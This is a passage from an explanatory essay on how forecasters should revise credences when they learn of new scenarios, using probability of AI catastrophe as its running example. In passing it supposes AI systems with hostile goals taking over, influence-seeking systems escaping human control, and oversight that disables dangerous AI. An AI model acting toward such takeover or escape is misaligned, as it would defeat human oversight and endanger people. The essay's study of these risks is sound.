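Pettigrew examined six of the arguments philosophers have offered for conditioning as the right response to evidence. He found that, between them, these arguments support three different norms when a person's awareness grows, so they don't yield a single rule for discoveries.

He calls the weakest norm Anything Goes, because it places no constraint on the new credences. Two of the arguments lead to it. Both concern plans for which credences to adopt after each piece of evidence one might receive. A person can use her current credences to calculate each plan's average accuracy, or the average practical value of the decisions it would lead to, and plans that follow conditioning do best on either measure. She cannot make the same calculation for discoveries, because the possibilities she currently considers do not specify which discovery she will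 make, and to consider a particular discovery is already to make it.

Two other arguments support the Weak Reflection Principle, under which a person's current credence must be a weighted average of the credences she might adopt later. One is that otherwise someone could offer her one set of bets now and another later that together lose her money whatever happens. The principle constrains how she plans to change her mind, but it doesn't rule out any actual change. A forecaster with a total of 7% could plan, for no good reason, to move to 12% after one discovery and to 2% after another, because the two average out to 7%. She could even jump to 50%, provided that some other discovery would have lowered the total. In a talk based on joint work with Steele, Stefánsson argued that rationality does strictly limit how people can expect to respond to awareness growth they anticipate.

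The last two arguments use the old credences to evaluate the new ones. By that standard, if a person has gained no evidence, her old credences do best. For a refinement, this supports Conservatism, under which she must keep her credence in every claim she had already considered. Pettigrew thinks this is too strict, since it would forbid the move to 1/4 for each of Jan's possible labels. For an expansion, the old credences do not cover the new possibility, so the calculation fails and the result is again Anything Goes.

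Conservatism would keep the first forecaster's total at 10%, because the accidental war only divides her catch-all. The second forecaster's result again depends on the description, because the war both divides "catastrophe" and adds an item to his list, "takeover, misuse, no catastrophe". If he treats it as a refinement of "catastrophe", his total stays at 7%, but if he treats it as an expansion of the list, these arguments give him no guidance.

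The second forecaster can't keep all three of his old probabilities. If he did, he would pay 5 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if there is a takeover, 2 cents for one worth a dollar if there is a catastrophe through misuse, and 93 cents for one worth a dollar if there is no catastrophe. Together the tickets cost him a dollar. He loses it if the accidental war happens and otherwise gets it back, so he can never make a profit. Pettigrew uses a bet of this kind to show that an expansion reveals a flaw in the old credences. The bet gives the forecaster a reason to lower at least one of the three probabilities, but it doesn't tell him which.

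Pettigrew also argues that Conservatism applies only while the old credences keep their authority, meaning that the person still sees the world through them. He thinks they tend to lose it when she realises that she would have started with different credences had she known of the new possibility. The loss is usually local, so learning a new political label may unsettle her views about Jan but not about how many white rhinos are left in the wild. In his view, no norm determines when credences should lose their authority. This is very permissive, since a forecaster could abandon his old total whenever he read an unsettling story. But based on Pettigrew's description, the forecaster can ask himself what he would have written if he had known about the accidental war when he first made his list.

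### Where the old total came from

The answer depends on how he arrived at 7%. In Mahtani's coin example, the credence of 1/2 in tails comes from the fairness of the coin, so it would have been the same if the person had always known about Stonehenge. In the flat example, the guest's credence in "a tenant" comes entirely from her credence in Bob.

A forecaster who estimated takeover at 5% and misuse at 2%, then added them to get 7%, is like the guest. If he had known about the war, he would have added its 2% and started at 9%, close to what the ratio rule gives him. He has good reason to preserve the odds between his old items, and the new scenario does raise his total risk.

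Another forecaster might have started from a general judgement about how well societies control dangerous technologies, settled on a 7% chance of catastrophe, and then divided it between takeover and misuse. Her position resembles the coin example. Unless the accidental war scenario changes her general judgement, she has good reason to keep the total at 7% and give the war a share of it. A total taken from a survey is harder to classify, because the respondents may have added up the routes to catastrophe they could think of.

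It can be hard to tell which kind of forecaster someone is, even for the forecaster himself. Mahtani's point about surprise offers a rough check. The forecaster can imagine seeing a news report of the accidental war the day before he read about the scenario. If he would have thought it was the kind of disaster his 7% allowed for, he should lean towards keeping the total. If he would have been astonished that AI could cause a catastrophe without a takeover or misuse, the 7% probably did not cover it. The check is imperfect because a scenario can seem less surprising after he has read about it.

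De Canson argues in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* that every discovery is really a refinement. If so, the accidental war was part of something the forecaster had already considered, but he would still have to decide whether it belonged to "catastrophe" or to "neither takeover nor misuse".

Many forecasters probably use both methods, adding up the routes they know and comparing the sum with an overall impression. Someone who trusts both equally could reasonably end up between 7% and 8.86%. New scenarios can also show that the overall impression was wrong. If a forecaster keeps her total at 7% and gives 2% each to the accidental war and two later scenarios, only 1% remains for takeover and misuse together. If she thinks those two are more likely than that, she has to raise her total or lower her estimates for the new scenarios.

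## The catch-all and whether the scenario was already counted

The first forecaster's total can stay at 10% because she had set aside 3% for unlisted routes, but this assumes that the 3% was a meaningful estimate. Philosophers of science have long argued about whether anyone can assign a probability to "something else", since scientists face the same difficulty when someone proposes a theory nobody had listed.

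### "Something else"

The statistician George Barnard argued in a discussion published in 1962 (transcribed in Mayo's *G.A. Barnard*, 2014) that probabilities add up to one only across a complete list, and that nobody can list every hypothesis that might explain some data. Leonard Savage, a founder of Bayesian decision theory, replied that anyone can complete a list by adding "something else". He thought its probability was usually very small, though perhaps poorly defined. Barnard then asked him for the probability that a penny comes up heads given "something else".

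Dennis Lindley, another Bayesian, suggested reserving a probability ε for new hypotheses and treating all the other probabilities as conditional on no new hypothesis turning up. Barnard answered that ε could be anything up to 1, and that the choice of letter had an emotional significance, since mathematicians use ε for tiny quantities. He also objected that two people's conditional probabilities are not comparable if they left out different hypotheses. Egon Pearson then suggested starting out fully aware that the probabilities are conditional and forgetting about it on reaching the answer.

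The second forecaster could easily do what Pearson described. On Lindley's reading, the forecaster's 7% is the chance of catastrophe assuming that no unlisted route causes one. If he puts the chance that one does, ε, at 3%, his total is 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.07, or 9.79%. He understates the risk if he reports 7% without stating that assumption.

Abner Shimony, a philosopher and physicist, introduced the term "catch-all" in 1970. His central principle, the "tempering condition", which he defends in *Vindication*, requires that a seriously proposed hypothesis start with enough credence to have a chance of acceptance by the end of an investigation. He deliberately left "seriously proposed" imprecise, but thought most researchers judge a proposal by whether it arose in circumstances that have produced good guesses before. The condition gives a forecaster a reason to take a carefully worked-out AI scenario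 seriously, but it doesn't specify which of her other credences to lower. The catch-all is not an obvious choice, because Shimony advised against giving it any number, as Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016) report in *New Theory about Old Evidence*.

### Drawing on the well

In a 1992 book, John Earman compared the catch-all to a well from which new theories draw their starting credence. A new theory's credence is "shaven off" the catch-all, and the credences in older theories stay the same. Romanovskiy (2022), in *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that*, shows that reverse Bayesianism gives this result, provided the old catch-all is equivalent to the new theory plus a new, smaller catch-all. The first forecaster is shaving off when she splits her 3% into 2% for the accidental war and 1% for routes still unlisted.

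One of Earman's complaints about this was that later theories get less and less probability, until a new one starts so low that it has little chance. The first forecaster would soon run into this problem. If she reads about another scenario that she finds just as plausible as the war, she can give it at most 1%, but she would have given it 2% if she had read about it first. If each new scenario takes two-thirds of what remains, as the war did, the third gets about 0.2% and the tenth about 0.0001%, though nothing about the tenth scenario justifies so low a figure.

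He also complained that shaving off leaves credence in the older theories unchanged, whereas in a scientific revolution they lose credence to the new theory, as the rival theories of Lorentz and Abraham did to special relativity.

Wenmackers and Romeijn avoid both problems by leaving the catch-all's probability indefinite and comparing only the stated hypotheses. In their example, a food inspector orders five dishes at a restaurant and tests each for salmonella. She assumes that a dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen takes the required precautions and a 20% chance if it does not. All five tests come back positive. That result is 3.2 million times more likely from a careless kitchen than from a careful one, but even a careless kitchen would produce it only about 1 time in 3,000. So she thinks of another explanation, contaminated test strips, which would make five positives certain.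 If she had initially thought contamination as likely as carelessness, she should now think it 3,125 times as likely. A new hypothesis can therefore easily overtake the older ones, even though the catch-all was never assigned a probability.

The drawback is that the inspector can say how much more likely one explanation is than another but not how likely any of them is. That may be enough for scientists choosing between rival theories, but a forecaster who wants the total risk needs the probabilities themselves. If the first forecaster kept only the ratio of takeover to misuse to no catastrophe (5:2:90), her total could be anywhere from 7.2%, if unlisted routes to catastrophe were impossible, to almost 100%, if they were nearly certain.

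### Evidence about the unknown

Barnard's question about the penny is still the main objection to giving the catch-all a number. To learn from evidence, a person needs to know how probable that evidence is under each item on her list, which statisticians call the likelihood. She can usually estimate this at least roughly for a definite hypothesis, but it is hard to do for a catch-all because it has no definite content. The philosopher Wesley Salmon thought that estimating a catch-all's likelihoods meant guessing the future history of science.

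The earlier safety test shows how much this can matter. The model had a 60% chance of failing it if a takeover was coming and a 20% chance otherwise. Suppose the first forecaster keeps the 20% figure for misuse and for no catastrophe but doubts that it suits her catch-all. She then has to estimate how likely the model is to fail if a catastrophe is coming by a route she cannot describe.

| Chance of failure if an unlisted route is coming | Her total after the model fails |
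|---|---|
| 5% | 16.5% |
| 20% | 18.2% |
| 60% | 22.4% |

All three rows start from the same 10%. The gap between 16.5% and 22.4% comes entirely from a number she may have no grounds for.

De Canson replies that people can know a lot about a possibility without knowing its content. She imagines someone who has been given a wrapped book and has thought of novels and poetry but never heard of short stories. If the friend who gave it loves experimental literature, that person has good reason to think the book is neither a novel nor poetry. A physicist who knows how many successful theories later turned out to be false has a similar reason to expect that no one has yet proposed the right one. De Canson adds that claims people can name are often just as hard to assess. Someone with no training in physics who hears of two candidate theories may understand them no better than she understands the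 claim that neither is true.

De Canson argues for always including a catch-all because orthodox Bayesianism requires anyone who considers a claim to consider its negation too. The recipient who considers "a novel or poetry" must therefore also have a credence in "neither", whether or not she expects to discover anything. When she learns about short stories, she divides "neither" into short stories and whatever is left, which is why de Canson counts every discovery as a refinement.

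Romanovskiy accepts that some catch-alls have usable numbers. If the listed hypothesis is that Mary is pregnant, the catch-all is that she is not, and the likelihood of a positive test under the catch-all is the test's false-positive rate. But he doubts that there are always grounds for such numbers. Scientists know a lot about syphilis but not whether it was native to Europe or came from the Americas, and they can't use the record of overturned theories in fundamental physics to decide how much credence to reserve for an origin nobody has suggested. He also rejects de Canson's earlier argument for always including a catch-all, because people often treat their list as complete for the moment without concluding that it is.

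De Canson has shown that a forecaster can have a reasonable credence in a scenario without a description of it, but not that every forecaster has such a credence. The second forecaster's list is a good example. The accidental war necessarily fell somewhere among the possibilities, but that doesn't mean he allowed for it.

### Covered by the words or counted in the estimate

Leonard Dung makes this point in a commentary on a method that estimates the risk by listing the ways humanity might survive. One of these is oversight, in which people detect and disable dangerous AI systems. Dung describes a future in which many powerful systems, some of them hostile to human goals, keep one another in check. Someone could define oversight broadly enough to include this future. But if the estimators never considered it when they assigned oversight a probability, their estimate omits it, and adding a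 "none of the above" category does not fix the omission.

The same distinction applies to routes to catastrophe. A scenario is covered by the wording of the forecaster's list if it falls under one of the headings. It is counted in her estimate if she would have given a lower number had she been sure that nothing of that kind could happen.

A category's wording may cover a scenario that the forecaster's estimate left out, or exclude one that the estimate included. Suppose the second forecaster reached his 5% for takeover by picturing one powerful AI system seizing control. He then reads that many ordinary systems acting together could also take over, and gives this 1%. His 5% was an estimate for one system only, so he should keep it and add about one percentage point, which brings his total to about 8%. Bradley's principle would instead have him split the old 5% into 4% and 1%, because the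 word "takeover" always covered both scenarios. Another forecaster might write "takeover, 5%" as shorthand for a general impression of how badly AI could go wrong. The accidental war is not a takeover, so her wording excludes it, but she may already have counted it in her 5%.

A catch-all covers every unlisted route by definition, but how far its probability accounts for them depends on how the forecaster chose it. Suppose the first forecaster had studied ten past industrial disasters and found that seven happened in ways engineers had listed and three in ways they had not. Having put the listed AI routes at 7%, she added 3% for the rest. She had never thought of the accidental war, but her 3% included it as one of the unlisted routes. Alternatively, she might have added 3% because 10% is a round number. Her list would look the same, but nothing about unlisted dangers would have influenced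 the figure, and she would have no reason to assume that it already included the war.

Dung goes further, arguing that nobody can estimate the probability of a group of scenarios without some concrete idea of what it contains. That seems too strong, because the record of ten disasters would give the forecaster some grounds for an estimate, though weak ones, since ten cases are few and AI may differ from the industries she studied. His warning applies fully to the round number.

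### A survey with a line for "other scenarios"

Some AI researchers have given a number for scenarios that a questionnaire did not name. In August 2020 Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent a survey to 135 researchers working on AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. The survey told them to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and asked how likely each of five scenarios was to be the one that had happened:

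- one AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world (the "Superintelligence" scenario, after Nick Bostrom's book)
- several AI systems that training has accidentally made influence-seeking eventually escape human control
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of the ones people care about
- developments in AI lead to or worsen a war between humans
- people deliberately misuse AI

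The median answers for the five named scenarios ranged from 10% to 12.5%, while the median for the sixth option, "other scenarios", was 20%. (Medians of separate questions need not add up to 100%.) The respondents disagreed widely, and each named scenario got 70% or more from at least one of them. They also had little confidence in their answers, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

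The 20% is good evidence that these researchers thought the list of five scenarios was incomplete. It is weaker evidence about catch-alls in the strict sense, since "other" meant other than the five on the form. Some respondents described the scenarios they had in mind, most of which had no public write-up. Such a scenario would be new to most readers when published, but the respondent who thought of it had already counted it.

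The accidental war would probably have belonged under "other scenarios" as well, because the survey's war scenario required deliberate human action as the immediate cause, and in the accidental war AI systems misread each other's moves. If so, a respondent who gave 20% to "other" was answering about a category that included the accidental war, but whether she took its risk into account depends on what she was thinking of when she chose that number.

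Clarke, Carlier and Schuett also found that 69% of respondents had lowered their probability for the "Superintelligence" scenario since their first year in the field. Most of the alternatives had become prominent only in the previous four years or so. The survey assumed a catastrophe and asked for each scenario's share of the probability, which can fall whether the total risk rises, falls or stays the same. The decline therefore doesn't establish that researchers made room for new scenarios by lowering the absolute probability of old ones. If a researcher once gave the scenario 80% of a 10% total and now gives it 40% of a 20% total, its absolute probability is still 8%.

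| Her total now | "Superintelligence" | All other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 10% in her first year | 8% | 2% |
| 5% | 2% | 3% |
| 10% | 4% | 6% |
| 20% | 8% | 12% |

In the last row she thinks the "Superintelligence" scenario is just as likely as before, and its share has halved only because she has added ten points of other risks. The survey organisers noted that respondents might have come to expect other catastrophes to happen first, without finding the original argument any weaker. Even if some respondents meant that the scenario's absolute probability had fallen, their answers do not show whether the lost points went to other scenarios or to no catastrophe. To find out, someone would have to ask the same people for their totals at both times.

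### Ord's allowance for the unforeseen

One well-known estimate, in the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), includes both a total and an allowance for unforeseen risks. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. He attributed about ten percentage points to AI systems whose goals conflict with human ones, about three to engineered pandemics, and about three to unforeseen risks from human activity. He listed other human-caused risks separately.

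Ord's total therefore already included something for new technological dangers, so adding the full probability of a newly described one to his one in six would count part of it twice. However, his allowance covered every kind of human activity, not AI specifically. His ten percentage points for AI cover only one broad type of AI catastrophe, so someone who used that figure alone would have no stated allowance for the rest.

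Ord's allowance for unforeseen risks is also too rough to show whether it already covers a new scenario that adds two percentage points. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that his numbers were meant to show the right order of magnitude. He might have written 2% or 5% instead.

His figure did prompt an argument of the kind de Canson thinks is possible, in which both sides used evidence to reason about dangers they could not describe. One reader objected that if unforeseen risks had a 3% chance of causing extinction, smaller disasters of the same kind should be much more frequent, but people do not observe them. Others replied that many of these risks depend on technologies that do not exist yet, so the absence of small disasters so far shows little.

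### Refilling the catch-all

After the first forecaster moves 2 percentage points from her catch-all to the accidental war, 1% remains for everything still unlisted. She may think that is too little and raise the catch-all to 2%. The extra point then has to come from the probability of no catastrophe, so her total risk rises to 11%.

If the original 3% was a considered estimate of all the risk from routes she had not listed, she should not refill it. The war was one of those routes, and she puts the risk from the others at 1%. Refilling would imply that the unlisted routes, including the war, had carried a 4% risk all along, so she would need a reason to think 3% was too low. A surprise may be such a reason if it shows that her list was less complete than she had believed. Another would be learning that AI is spreading into more parts of life than she had assumed, which opens more routes.

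Refilling the catch-all after every discovery is harder to defend. Suppose she always restores it to 3%, so that each new scenario worth 2% adds two points to her total. If she expects to read about five more such scenarios and foresees nothing that would offset them, she expects to end at 20%. The Weak Reflection Principle, discussed above, requires her present credence to be an average of those she might hold later, so she should be at 20% already. Her mistake would be starting with a catch-all that she expected to prove too small.

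If she never refills the catch-all, she runs into the problem Earman described. With 1% left in it, she cannot give 2% to another plausible scenario without lowering another estimate. The lack of room in the catch-all is not evidence against the scenario, so if she finds it convincing, she should let the total rise and accept that her allowance was too small.

### A range instead of a number

Anthony DiGiovanni considers how people who want to do the most good should choose between strategies when they cannot conceive of many of the possible consequences. He proposes representing a person's beliefs with a set of probability distributions instead of a single number. The set covers the different ways of making both her named possibilities and her catch-all precise. Under his proposal, she should call one strategy better than another only if it has the higher expected value under every distribution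 in the set.

He gives two reasons for treating the catch-all this way. First, to learn from a discovery, a person would need to know how likely they were to make it given different possible contents of the catch-all, and he thinks nobody has a good basis for judging that. Second, people tend to notice possibilities that interest them or that those around them discuss, so the scenarios on a forecaster's list may be a poor sample of those missing from it. He also doesn't think broad headings that cover every possible future solve the problem, because each heading would still need its own catch-all. As Dung argues, a description can cover every future without counting them.

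Under the proposal, the first forecaster might replace her 3% catch-all with a range from 1% to 8%. Adding her 7% for takeover and misuse gives a total of 8% to 15%. She then assigns 2% to the accidental war. If her catch-all was at least 2%, the whole amount can come out of it, and her total need not change. If it was only 1%, her total must rise from 8% to at least 9%. If she makes only the necessary changes, her range becomes 9% to 15%. Raising only the bottom of the range makes sense if she was sure about the routes she could name and very unsure about the others.

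The forecaster still has to choose where the range starts and ends, and she may have no better grounds for 1% and 8% than she had for 3%. In a worked example, DiGiovanni assumes that research on controlling AI systems could lower the chance of AI permanently taking over the future by up to two percentage points or raise it by up to one. Given this and similar ranges for other quantities, the research does good under some assumptions and harm under others, so he concludes that its supporters cannot say it is better than doing nothing. A reader of his essay objected that when people look hard for a serious problem and find none, that is evidence that one is unlikely. By the same reasoning, the forecaster would lower the top of her range as more people search for new routes without finding plausible ones, though by less if they all search in the same places.

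### Checking an old estimate

To find out whether she had already counted a scenario, a forecaster should first check what she wrote before she heard of it. An estimate with a line for unlisted routes, like Ord's, at least shows that she had considered them. If she wrote only a total, or filled in a form with no "other" option, she has to rely on memory, and she can easily come to believe mistakenly that she had allowed for the scenario.

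She should then look at how she reached the number on that line. It probably covers scenarios she had not imagined if she based it on past surprises or on a comparison with other technologies, but probably not if she chose it to round off the total. In that case it may well be too small, since people tend to neglect "other" items. Writing her reason beside the figure would make this much easier to check years later.

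Another test is to imagine that the scenario turns out to be impossible. Suppose the first forecaster took the war's 2% from her catch-all, which kept her total at 10%. She then learns that no such war can happen. Conditioning on that lowers her total to 8 ÷ 98, or 8.2%. If the war was already among her worries, the fall is right. If 8.2% seems absurd to her, because hearing about a danger and then dismissing it should leave her where she began, her original 10% did not include the war, and she should have raised her total when she first read about it. If she had instead taken the 2% from "no catastrophe" and raised her total to 12%, ruling out the war would have returned it to 10.2%, close to where she started.

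## When the discovery is itself evidence

A forecaster who reads about the accidental war learns what the scenario is, and also that somebody has just found a credible route to catastrophe that was missing from her list. She could have learned only that a new route had been found, if a colleague had told her about a convincing new scenario she hadn't yet read. Any change she would then make to her estimate of the total risk would be a response to the discovery itself, because she wouldn't yet know what the scenario was.

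Separating the two helps because the ordinary rule for evidence applies to the discovery. Even before she thought of the accidental war, she could have assigned a probability to somebody describing a credible new route this year, and she can condition on that event when it happens.

### The chance that the estimate is wrong

A list of routes to catastrophe is part of an argument for a total, and the argument may have a flaw. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how this possibility should enter an estimate of risk. They imagine a report that puts the probability of some catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the claim that the argument is sound, then

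P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A),

where P(X | A) means the probability of X supposing that A is true. Suppose a reader thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of the catastrophe if it is. The second half of the formula then comes to about one in a million, a thousand times the report's own figure. Nearly all the risk comes from the possibility that the report is mistaken.

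The chance that the report's argument is flawed may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite a study estimating that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred medical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. An argument can fail because of an error in its background theory, in the model built from that theory, or in the calculations. One kind of modelling error is leaving out something relevant, for example by considering only the Earth and an asteroid when other planets affect the asteroid's path. A forecaster who leaves a route to catastrophe off her list makes this kind of error.

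The correction matters most when the stated risk is tiny. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the point to the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. A physicist had spoken of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that it would produce a disastrous black hole, but the chance of a mistake in the reasoning behind such a number is far greater than that. By contrast, *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) observes that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are very far from tiny. Ord and colleagues expected the correction to moderate estimates to be small, perhaps from 10% to 10.001%.

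A flaw is very improbable in that illustration, but few AI forecasters could say the same of their lists. If the chance of a serious omission is 20%, the second half of the formula can be large whatever the starting estimate. Allowing for a flaw can also lower the total. Suppose someone's argument implies a 95% chance of catastrophe, but she thinks there is a 20% chance that the argument is flawed and would put the risk at 30% if it were. Her total should be 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.30, or 82%.

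### A discovery that raises the total

Suppose a forecaster is 80% confident that her list of routes to catastrophe is nearly complete. If it is, she puts the total risk at 6%. If important routes are missing, she puts it at 20%, counting every route, listed or not. Her overall estimate is therefore 0.8 × 0.06 + 0.2 × 0.20, or 8.8%.

If her list is nearly complete, there is little left to find, and she gives a 20% chance that somebody will describe a credible new route in the coming year. If much is missing, she gives an 80% chance. Her credence that a new scenario will appear is therefore 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, or 32%, with half coming from each case. If one appears, her credence that her list is nearly complete falls from 80% to 50%, and her total rises to 13%. If none appears, her credence that the list is nearly complete rises to 94%, and her total falls to about 6.8%.

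The forecaster raises her total to 13% because she now trusts her list less, not because of how likely the new scenario is. The scenario's own 2% is part of that 13%, which already covers all routes, so she should not add it on top. Reading the details may still move the total up or down, for instance if she learns of a weakness in how armies supervise AI.

How much the discovery changes her estimate depends on how much more likely it was if the list was incomplete than if it was nearly complete. The table keeps everything else in the example the same.

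| Chance of a new scenario if the list is nearly complete | Chance if much is missing | Total if one appears | Total if none appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 13% | 6.8% |
| 20% | 30% | 9.8% | 8.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| 90% | 95% | 8.9% | 7.6% |

In the third row, scenarios appear equally often in both cases, so the discovery is not evidence either way. This could happen if the number of scenarios depended only on how many people were writing them. In the last row, the field is so busy that somebody publishes a plausible scenario almost every year. Another one is therefore weak evidence, and a year without any would be more informative. AI risk is probably closer to this row than it was twenty years ago, because many more people now write about it. A forecaster can also move herself towards the last row by loosening her standard for "credible" so that every variation on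 an old scenario counts as new. She needs to settle that standard before the year begins.

Repeated discoveries have less and less effect. With the numbers in the first row, a second new scenario the following year would raise her total from 13% to 17.2%, and a third would raise it to 19.2%. It can't pass 20%, her estimate for the case in which much is missing, unless she revises that estimate too. If the second year brought nothing, her total would return to 8.8%. (This treats the years as independent once the state of her list is fixed, and ignores the fact that each discovery fills one of the gaps.)

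Halpern and Piermont's rule is the extreme case, in which a discovery proves that the list was incomplete. Most forecasters learn less from a discovery, because they already assumed that their lists had omissions, though only minor ones.

All this depends on having some view of how likely the list is to be incomplete. Steele and Stefánsson suggest that a person can form one by asking whether her situation resembles earlier ones in which she later found that she had overlooked something, and whether it is more complex than the ones she has handled well. Their main example for both questions is a radically new technology. Such considerations are a reason to take omissions seriously, but choosing between 20% and 40% is still a matter of judgement.

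### Expected future credence

In every row of the table, the two possible totals average 8.8% when weighted by how likely the forecaster thinks each one is. In the first row, 0.32 × 13% + 0.68 × 6.8% gives 8.8%. This holds for conditioning in general and fits the Weak Reflection Principle, under which a person's present credence should equal the weighted average of the credences she might come to hold. If that average were higher, she would already have reason to be more confident.

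People can still predict which way they will probably change their minds. The forecaster in the example is 68% sure that her total will fall this year, but the probable fall is small and the less probable rise is larger, so they cancel on average.

Joe Carlsmith, who had written a report on AI risk, applied the principle to his own views in a 2023 essay. He had noticed that many people became much more worried whenever a company released a better AI model, even if they had expected better models. In his example, someone gives an 80% chance that GPT-6, then hypothetical, will be frighteningly capable. She puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Her total should already be 42%, and it will probably rise to 50% when the model arrives. If she says 10% today, she is ignoring her own forecast about GPT-6.

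The principle also limits how strongly a person can expect a large rise in her credence. She should think it at most 50% likely that her credence will double, and at most 10% likely that it will grow tenfold. If the probability of doubling were above 50%, her expected credence would be higher than her present one even if it fell to zero in every other case.

Carlsmith used these limits to criticise himself. In 2021 he put the risk of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that the relevant kind of AI would exist by then at 65%. Together the figures implied that he would be about 92% sure of survival if such systems existed, but he realised that he would be far more frightened than that. He more than doubled his estimate soon afterwards. By the rule, he should have thought in 2021 that the chance of such an increase was less than 50%. He thought the increase might reflect new evidence,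 but that the old number might also have been wrong, and he advised people in this position to admit the error rather than keep an estimate for the sake of consistency.

The same arithmetic applies to people waiting for a better scenario. Suppose a sceptic puts the total risk at 0.05% because nobody has described a convincing route to catastrophe. She thinks there is a 10% chance that somebody will do so within five years, which would raise her estimate to 1%. That possibility alone adds 0.1 percentage points to the estimate she should expect to hold by then, so her present figure should be at least twice as high. Carlsmith makes this argument about people waiting for a paper in a leading journal.

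Some predictable increases in estimated risk are harmless. Katja Grace, an AI risk researcher, suggested imagining a passenger in a boat on a river. The passenger thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and a 10% chance that any waterfall there is big enough to kill her, so she puts her chance of dying at 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile down will say so. She therefore thinks there is an 80% chance that she will see no sign and raise her estimate to 10%, even though she also expects to survive. A forecaster who thinks powerful AI is likely but probably safe could become more worried for the same reason as it approaches. But her worry should grow only by the amount her earlier figures implied, just as the missing sign would not justify the passenger in raising her estimate to 50%.

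A forecaster who expects the next scenario to alarm her will find it harder to decide whether to raise her estimate now, because vivid details can be alarming without being informative. Carlsmith gives the example of someone with a phobia of flying who knows she will overestimate the risk of a crash once she is on the plane. She should not raise her estimate in advance to match. Still, Carlsmith generally trusts his later self more than his present self, because by then he will have seen more of what happened. A forecaster should adjust in advance only for changes of mind that she would now endorse.

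A forecaster may also have reason to lower her estimate. One participant in an online discussion of unknown existential risks noted that recently discovered risks tend to look more probable than older ones. New technologies may be more dangerous, or people may estimate risks poorly before they have studied them for long. If the forecaster has seen several scenarios lose plausibility after a few years of criticism, she should expect the accidental war scenario to lose some too, and give it a lower probability now than her first impression suggests.

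### Scenarios nobody can describe yet

Carlsmith's examples involve evidence that a person can specify in advance, such as an impressive model or a missing sign. The principle may not cover next year's scenarios, because a forecaster cannot specify them yet.

Steele and Stefánsson argue that a version of the reflection principle, which they call Awareness Reflection, holds when a person anticipates awareness growth. If she predicts that the only change before some later date will be that she becomes aware of more possibilities, her present credence in a claim should equal the credence she expects to have in it then. They reason that her later self will be just as rational and well informed and will have thought of more, so she has no grounds for distrusting her later judgement. She doesn't need to predict what she will think of, only to consider how it might affect her credence in claims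 she already understands, such as "AI causes a catastrophe by some route".

In their illustration, someone planning a day at the beach gives 0.4 to sun, 0.4 to cloud and 0.2 to a kind of weather she has forgotten. She thinks that remembering it is equally likely to leave her with 0.6 in sun and 0.2 in cloud or the reverse. Each averages 0.4, so she satisfies Awareness Reflection. Yet she is certain to break the ratio rule, since sun and cloud are equally likely now and one will be three times as likely as the other afterwards. Similarly, under Awareness Reflection, a forecaster whose total has just reached 13% can expect the details of the new scenario to move her to 9% or 17% with equal probability. She cannot expect them either to leave her at 13% or to raise her to 17%, with no chance of a fall, because her expected total would then be above 13%.

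They support the principle with a betting argument, which the numbers above can illustrate. Suppose the forecaster gives a 32% chance that she will be at 13% by the end of the year, but thinks that even then the real chance of catastrophe would be only 9%. Today she agrees to sell, for 9 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if there is a catastrophe, with the deal void unless she reaches 13%. If she does reach it, she will willingly buy an identical ticket for 13 cents, losing 4 cents on the two trades. She also accepts a side bet that costs 1.28 cents and pays 4 cents if she reaches 13%, which is a fair price at 32%. If she reaches 13%, the side bet covers her loss on the tickets but not its own cost. If she doesn't, she loses only what she paid for the side bet, so she is down 1.28 cents either way.

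Two conditions restrict the use of Awareness Reflection here. First, it excludes what Steele and Stefánsson call epistemic interferences, such as a drug or an experience so disruptive that it changes how a person thinks. A frightening story might occasionally count as one. Second, the person must have definite credences about what she will later believe, and many forecasters have none. Someone who has never asked herself what her total might be in a year cannot violate the principle. It also doesn't constrain the second forecaster, who had no catch-all, if it never occurred to him that his list might grow.

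A new publication usually contains facts and arguments as well as new possibilities, so it rarely changes only which possibilities a forecaster is aware of. This is less of a problem because her current credence should equal her expected future credence when she anticipates ordinary evidence too. A forecaster who plans to refill her catch-all after every discovery must therefore either raise her total today or, if she doesn't trust her later judgement, drop the plan.

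### When new scenarios replace old ones

Forecasters may also lose confidence in old scenarios as they add new ones. If the losses and gains always balance, the total never changes. A sound catch-all could produce this pattern, but so could a forecaster who holds to the same total regardless of the reasons for it.

*A shift in arguments for AI risk* (Adamczewski, 2019) described a change of this kind. Early arguments, above all in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, concerned an AI system with the wrong goals whose abilities jump suddenly. The jump allowed one system to overpower everyone else and left people no chance to learn from smaller failures. Paul Christiano and Katja Grace later argued that AI with the wrong goals could make humanity lose control of the future even if progress was gradual. Other people worried about misuse, war between great powers, or competition that wears away human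 values. Adamczewski thought that the newer arguments were less detailed than the old one, and that the dangers unrelated to AI systems' goals were rarely existential. If he was right, a forecaster would have needed some further reason to move all of her credence in the old scenario to the newer ones.

In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, a 2018 talk to effective altruists (people who try to use evidence to do the most good), Garfinkel called the general pattern "justification drift". He said that if a community's interest in AI stays constant while its reasons change, that is a warning sign, because it may indicate motivated reasoning. He meant interest in AI as a cause, which can persist after the estimated risk falls. His own views are an example. In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, a 2020 question-and-answer thread, he wrote that he no longer found the central argument of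 *Superintelligence* very compelling and put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next century at 0.1% to 1%, but he still considered work on AI safety a high priority.

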